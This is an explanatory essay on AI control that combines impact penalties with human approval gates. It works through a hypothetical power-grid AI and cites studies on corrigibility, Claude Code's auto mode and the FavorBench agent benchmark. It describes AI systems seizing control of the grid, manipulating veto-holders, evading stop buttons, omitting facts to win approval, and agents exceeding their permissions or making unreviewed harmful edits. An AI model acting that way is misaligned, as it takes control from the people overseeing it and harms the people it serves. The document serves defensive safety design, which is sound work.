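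Penalties and approval can't be combined by treating a missing approval as one more amount to subtract from a plan's score. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, rules this out because a large enough benefit could outweigh the subtraction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an agent in training may accept a large negative reward if it expects bigger rewards later, whereas blocking the action removes the option. Blocking also gives more work to people, who must understand which actions could end badly.

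In a combined design, the approval gate limits what the AI may do, and the penalty ranks the remaining plans. Designers can connect the two in several ways.

### One measure for both jobs

A gate needs an impact estimate before it can decide whether to ask, and a penalty already includes a formula for impact, R. Designers can use R for both. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a related device, an interlock that stops an AI when a measure of its power passes a limit:

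stop if U_p > U_max

Holtman treats U_p, the total reward the AI expects to achieve, as a measure of power from any source, including intelligence and resources. The interlock protects against growth so rapid that people would have no time to press a stop button. An approval gate could apply the same kind of test but send a request to a reviewer instead of shutting the AI down.

A calculated impact measure has some advantages over the language model that screens actions in Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent. The measure gives the same plan the same score however the AI words its request, and the operator can adjust the approval threshold precisely. But Mozannar and colleagues tell their language model to require approval whenever it is unsure. A score alone doesn't show how uncertain it is, so designers would also need to calculate how far off it might be.

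### Small actions and side effects

Below the threshold, the penalty can work much as it would without a gate, but its weight μ is easier to choose. If the blackout goes through the gate, μ only has to make the AI choose sensible small actions. Any value between 1.5 and 7.5 makes the AI isolate the substation and also prefer isolation to the seizure, so the penalty still protects the grid if the gate fails.

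The penalty can also limit the side effects of a plan that needs approval. Suppose 36 of the blackout's 40 units of impact come from two million people losing power for six hours, and the other 4 are side effects. A rougher version of the plan also shuts down a waterworks. Its benefit is 102 instead of 100, and it has 10 units of side effects instead of 4.

An AI restrained only by an approval gate would request the rougher version because it yields 2 more units of benefit, and the engineer would have to notice the effect on the waterworks. With μ at 3 and the penalty applied only to side effects, the gentler plan scores 88 and the rougher one 72. The engineer therefore receives the better plan, even if she would have missed the difference.

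### Exempting an approved outcome

To penalize only the side effects, designers need a way to leave the approved outcome out of the measure. Armstrong and Levinstein propose one for an AI that sends its users a message, O:

R = max over w of |P(w given AI on and O) − P(w given AI off and O)|

Each w is a possible description of the world. The formula compares worlds with and without the AI, but only those in which the same message, O, goes out. A random message generator ensures that O could appear even if the AI were off. Because O is the same in both cases, it adds nothing to R, but anything else the AI does still counts.

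An approved blackout could work in the same way. The chance that two million people lose power tonight might be 0.1% without the AI and 95% with it, a difference of 94.9 percentage points. If the comparison includes only worlds in which the operator orders the blackout, the chance is about 100% with or without the AI, so the difference disappears. In those worlds, the chance that the AI holds every company's passwords tomorrow might still be 1% without it and 60% with it, so secretly seizing them would still incur a large penalty.

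This blocks the AI's other routes of influence, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous. In a combined system, the penalty no longer restrains the exempted part of the plan, so the reviewer has to judge that part without the penalty's protection.

The danger depends on what the operator exempts from the penalty. If the exemption covers the AI's list of commands, it also covers any breaker timings in that list that would wreck a generator. A narrower exemption would cover only the outcome, such as a six-hour power cut in a stated region, and the wrecked generator would still count as a side effect.

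Armstrong and Levinstein describe an impact penalty that exempts a result people announce afterwards. In their example, an AI gives stock-market advice and its users later announce whether the advice was good. The penalty then compares worlds in which the users got rich on the AI's advice with worlds in which they got rich by luck. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably possible, so they suggest a choice among a thousand stocks, where a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best. The announcement must not become the AI's goal, because the AI could then pursue it by dangerous means.

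This version could also prevent the AI from undoing a rescue to reduce its measured impact. If both sides of the comparison are worlds in which the attack failed, restarting the attack would not bring the AI closer to the baseline. However, this version is less suitable for an unprecedented rescue, such as saving Earth from an asteroid. The only worlds in which the asteroid misses Earth without the AI's help may be very unusual, so requiring the outcome to resemble them would provide little protection.

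### Plans that people can stop halfway

Approval would be less risky if people could reverse it after learning more. Arbital defines an "abortable" plan as one that people can, at any time, turn fairly quickly into a plan with low impact. Switching off the AI isn't enough, because if it was building tiny self-copying machines, they have to stop too. Holtman's interlock raises a similar issue, since the stopped AI does nothing from then on. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown procedure.

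The operator could require the AI to submit an abort procedure with every request. For the blackout, the procedure would list the order in which crews should reconnect districts, and the gate would check before each command that the procedure still worked. If engineers discovered after an hour that the alarm was false and needed another hour to restore power, the blackout would last two hours instead of six. A seizure of control would fail this requirement, because people might be unable to make the AI hand it back.

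Whether a plan counts as abortable also depends on the impact measure. If the measure ignores who controls the equipment, a plan could count as abortable even though the operators would remain locked out after every light came back on.

### Keeping the reviewer able to refuse

An AI that needs approval may have a reason to influence the reviewer, and a penalty on gaining power could weaken that reason. But a general measure may hardly register the loss of one person's judgment. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI which regards its goal as settled benefits from making a human veto less likely, even if the goal is human welfare. Such a goal rules out killing everyone, but it doesn't rule out manipulating the few people who hold the veto. If the AI's objective adds up welfare across a population, the cost of capturing those people is proportional to:

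number of people who hold the veto ÷ number of people whose welfare counts

If two engineers review the plans of an AI that serves two million people, there is one reviewer for every million users. A penalty that averages everyone's ability to act would barely change if both engineers lost the ability to refuse. Clark's argument is theoretical and excludes AIs that expect human oversight to correct the AIs' own mistakes, but it gives designers a reason to separately measure reviewers' ability to refuse.

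*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a similar design with five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for a person's decision, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The low-impact objective is a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), adapted for an AI that can't observe everything. Nayebi limits the possible benefit of the task and gives the higher objectives enough weight that the task can't outweigh them.

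Nayebi proves that in a single decision, the best policy under these objectives always waits for the person and leaves the switch working. The paper also proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation over many decisions, if the AI learns its objectives accurately enough. These results are theoretical. The proof that people benefit on average also assumes a person who stops the AI whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than stopping it. Anthropic's testers did not meet that standard, since they approved 86.4% of dangerous commands.

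The AI could also satisfy the truthfulness objective while omitting the sensor reading that would have made the engineer refuse, because the objective requires only that each statement be true.

A penalty on power could discourage the AI from asking for approval. Permission to act increases what the AI can do, so a measure like AUP might count a successful request as a gain in power. Designers would have to exclude the permission itself from the penalty but still count any change in the reviewer's ability to refuse.

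Holtman tries to remove the incentive from the planning process instead. His AI plans in a simulated world where the interlocks have no effect, so it gains nothing directly by preventing someone from pressing the stop button. An indirect incentive remains, because if the AI plans to threaten people, the threats may work better once it has blocked their access to the button. Holtman notes that such a plan may or may not raise the AI's expected reward enough to trigger the power limit, and he recommends several redundant safety mechanisms.

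### The combined rule on the power grid

The combination can be written as a single rule:

Among the permitted plans, choose the one with the highest u − μ(R − N)

N is the impact of the outcome the reviewer has approved, or 0 if she hasn't approved one. A plan is permitted if the reviewer has approved it or if R is no higher than the impact threshold. Subtracting N is a simpler version of Armstrong and Levinstein's method, which changes the worlds the formula compares.

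The AI also needs a rule for deciding what to request. If it applied the full penalty, the blackout would score −20 at a μ of 3, and the AI would never ask the engineer to approve it. Instead, the AI scores a request as if she had already approved its main outcome, but only if that outcome is on the operator's list of possible exemptions. The list might include a temporary regional blackout but not a transfer of control. The blackout then scores 88, isolating one substation scores 35, and the seizure scores −25 because the full penalty still applies to it.

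The next table compares the three designs when the AI is certain that the attack is real. The threshold is 30, and the gate has no absolute ban on the seizure. Each further substation the AI isolates adds 4 units of benefit and 5 of impact.

| Situation | Penalty only, μ = 1 | Penalty only, μ = 3 | Gate only | Both, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack, careful engineer | Seizes the grid | Isolates one substation | Blackout, after she refuses a seizure | Blackout |
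| Real attack, nobody answers | Seizes the grid | Isolates one substation | Isolates one substation after another | Isolates one substation |
| Real attack, engineer approves everything | Seizes the grid | Isolates one substation | Seizes the grid | Blackout |
| False alarm, careful engineer | Seizes the grid | Isolates one substation | Isolates one substation after another | Isolates one substation |
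| False alarm, engineer approves everything | Seizes the grid | Isolates one substation | Seizes the grid | Wrongful blackout |

The combination does best when the attack is real and the engineer approves everything, because the AI never requests the seizure. It also prevents small steps from adding up when nobody answers. When μ is 3, each further substation subtracts 15 and adds only 4, so the AI stops after one.

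But the combination doesn't help when the reviewer is absent. The AI isolates one substation and the attack may continue, so the operator still needs holding actions and pre-authorization. The combination also doesn't protect people from a false alarm if the engineer approves without checking. In that case, a strict penalty alone would have led to less damage.

### Two layers with the same blind spot

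If the penalty and the approval gate use the same impact measure, one error can defeat both. If the measure ignores control and gives seizing the grid an R of 10, the AI can do it without approval. At a μ of 3, seizing the grid then scores 80 and isolating the substation scores 35, so the AI takes over the grid when nobody is available to approve a blackout.

If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous plans get past both, but if they rely on the same faulty measure, the full 10% may. Designers can reduce this risk by basing the two safeguards on different information. The penalty might measure the AI's own power, while the approval gate uses fixed rules about who controls the equipment and how many people could lose electricity. Using two measures is less convenient than using one, and both can still miss the same plans if the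 same people designed them.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives a rare estimate of how much two layers overlap. The automated check and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers blocked only 6 of those 116, so 110 commands would have got past both:

1,053 − 937 − 6 = 110

The testers blocked about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. Adding a person would therefore have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. This suggests that the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, though the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

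A more attentive reviewer who stopped 59.6% of the commands the check missed, the rate at which Ting Yan's participants blocked actions outside the assigned task, would have let only about 47 through. That estimate may be too low, because commands the check misses may also be harder for people to recognise.

Anthropic's check judges each action after the agent has chosen it. The agent doesn't weigh impact while planning, because the check isn't a penalty in its objective. The experiment shows that a distracted person may add little to an automated safeguard, but it can't show whether an impact penalty would improve the plans that person receives.

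### Less penalty when the stakes are highest

Exempting an approved outcome removes the penalty from the largest part of the plan, where a mistake would do the most damage. It also makes the AI request approval too readily. If benefits are proportional to the probability of a real attack, p, the blackout request scores 100p − 12 when μ is 3. That is the highest score whenever the attack is more than 12% likely, so the engineer could receive a request to cut off two million people over an alarm that is probably false by the AI's own estimate.

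Designers can fix this by counting the harm of the blackout in the AI's goal. If a wrongful blackout does 200 units of harm, as in the earlier example, the request scores:

100p − 200(1 − p) − 12

The AI then prefers the blackout to isolating the substation only when p is above about 79%. The harm no longer counts as impact, but someone had to put a value on it. That is reasonable for a known outcome such as a six-hour power cut, because estimating its harm beforehand is much easier for the operator than listing everything the AI might do.

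The exemption should also begin only when the reviewer approves and end when the approval expires. If she approves six hours without power, a seventh hour should count in full toward the penalty.

### Less care from people

Each safeguard can make people less careful with the other. Designers may choose a weak penalty because a person will review the plan, and the reviewer may assume the penalty has already removed the worst options. Something like this may have happened in Yan's study, where people who had set rules in advance approved more of the out-of-scope actions they still saw.

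Suppose an engineer catches 60% of bad plans without a penalty, so 40% get through. A penalty that prevents half of the bad plans reduces this to 20% if she stays just as careful. If relying on the penalty lowers her catch rate to 30%, then 35% get through. If, at that lower catch rate, the penalty prevents only 40% of bad plans, then 42% get through, slightly more than with no penalty.

The operator can guard against this by testing the layers separately, to check that each would be worth having even if the other failed. It can run the AI in simulation with the gate switched off to see what the penalty prevents, and use drills to see what the engineer catches without the penalty.

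One working product, Claude Code's auto mode, divides decisions between an automated check and a person. The check handles most actions, a person takes over after repeated blocks, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. To run one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or enter the command personally.

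This arrangement guards against one safeguard cancelling another. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip the check.

Anthropic reports that the check stopped Claude from getting more access within the company than its task required. Someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the check detected the mismatch. A grid operator would also want to compare what the engineer approved with what the AI's commands would let it do.

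### A penalty and a reviewer in the same test environment

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a harm penalty and a constantly available reviewer, but never together. Their benchmark, FavorBench, puts two AI agents in a shared codebase. One agent needs a change to a file that only the other can edit. It is supposed to send the change to a reviewer, but the reviewer stops answering after two practice tasks. The other agent can then make the change as a favor, without review.

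Choudhury and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna tasks in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's software, although a safe alternative exists. 200 of the tasks had no penalty and 200 had one. The penalty was a rule in the agents' instructions that took 10 points from everyone for each of the absent team's tests that failed. The agents learned of any losses after each task.

| | No penalty | Harm penalty | Feedback tracing the damage to specific edits |
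|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unreviewed favor | 77.5% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| Share of favors that did harm | 43.9% | 24.1% | 20.7% |
| Tasks the requesting agent completed | 77.5% | 70.5% | 83.5% |

The penalty reduced the number of harmful favors from about 68 to 34, but the requesting agent also completed 14 fewer tasks. In one case, the penalty led an owner to create a separate size limit for the program that needed the change, instead of raising the limit for every program that used it. In another case, the penalty discouraged a favor that would have been safe. Detailed feedback left about 36 harmful favors without reducing the number of completed tasks. But the feedback came only after the damage, which would be too late to prevent a wrongful blackout.

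The reviewer had a much larger effect in a smaller test of 100 tasks per condition. When the reviewer was always available, unreviewed favors fell from 54% of tasks to zero, and the requesting agent's completion rate rose from 54% to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues programmed this reviewer to answer every request and approve only harmless changes, so the test measured the effect of perfect approval rather than human approval.

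The study also tested instructions for when the reviewer is absent, on a mix of risky and harmless tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favors from 86% of tasks to 61%, but the share that did harm stayed about the same, because owners saw the requests in a shared channel and made the changes anyway. Telling agents to change only what their own task required eliminated favors. If this carries over to a grid AI, a limit on what it may do when nobody answers would work better than a reminder to ask the right person.
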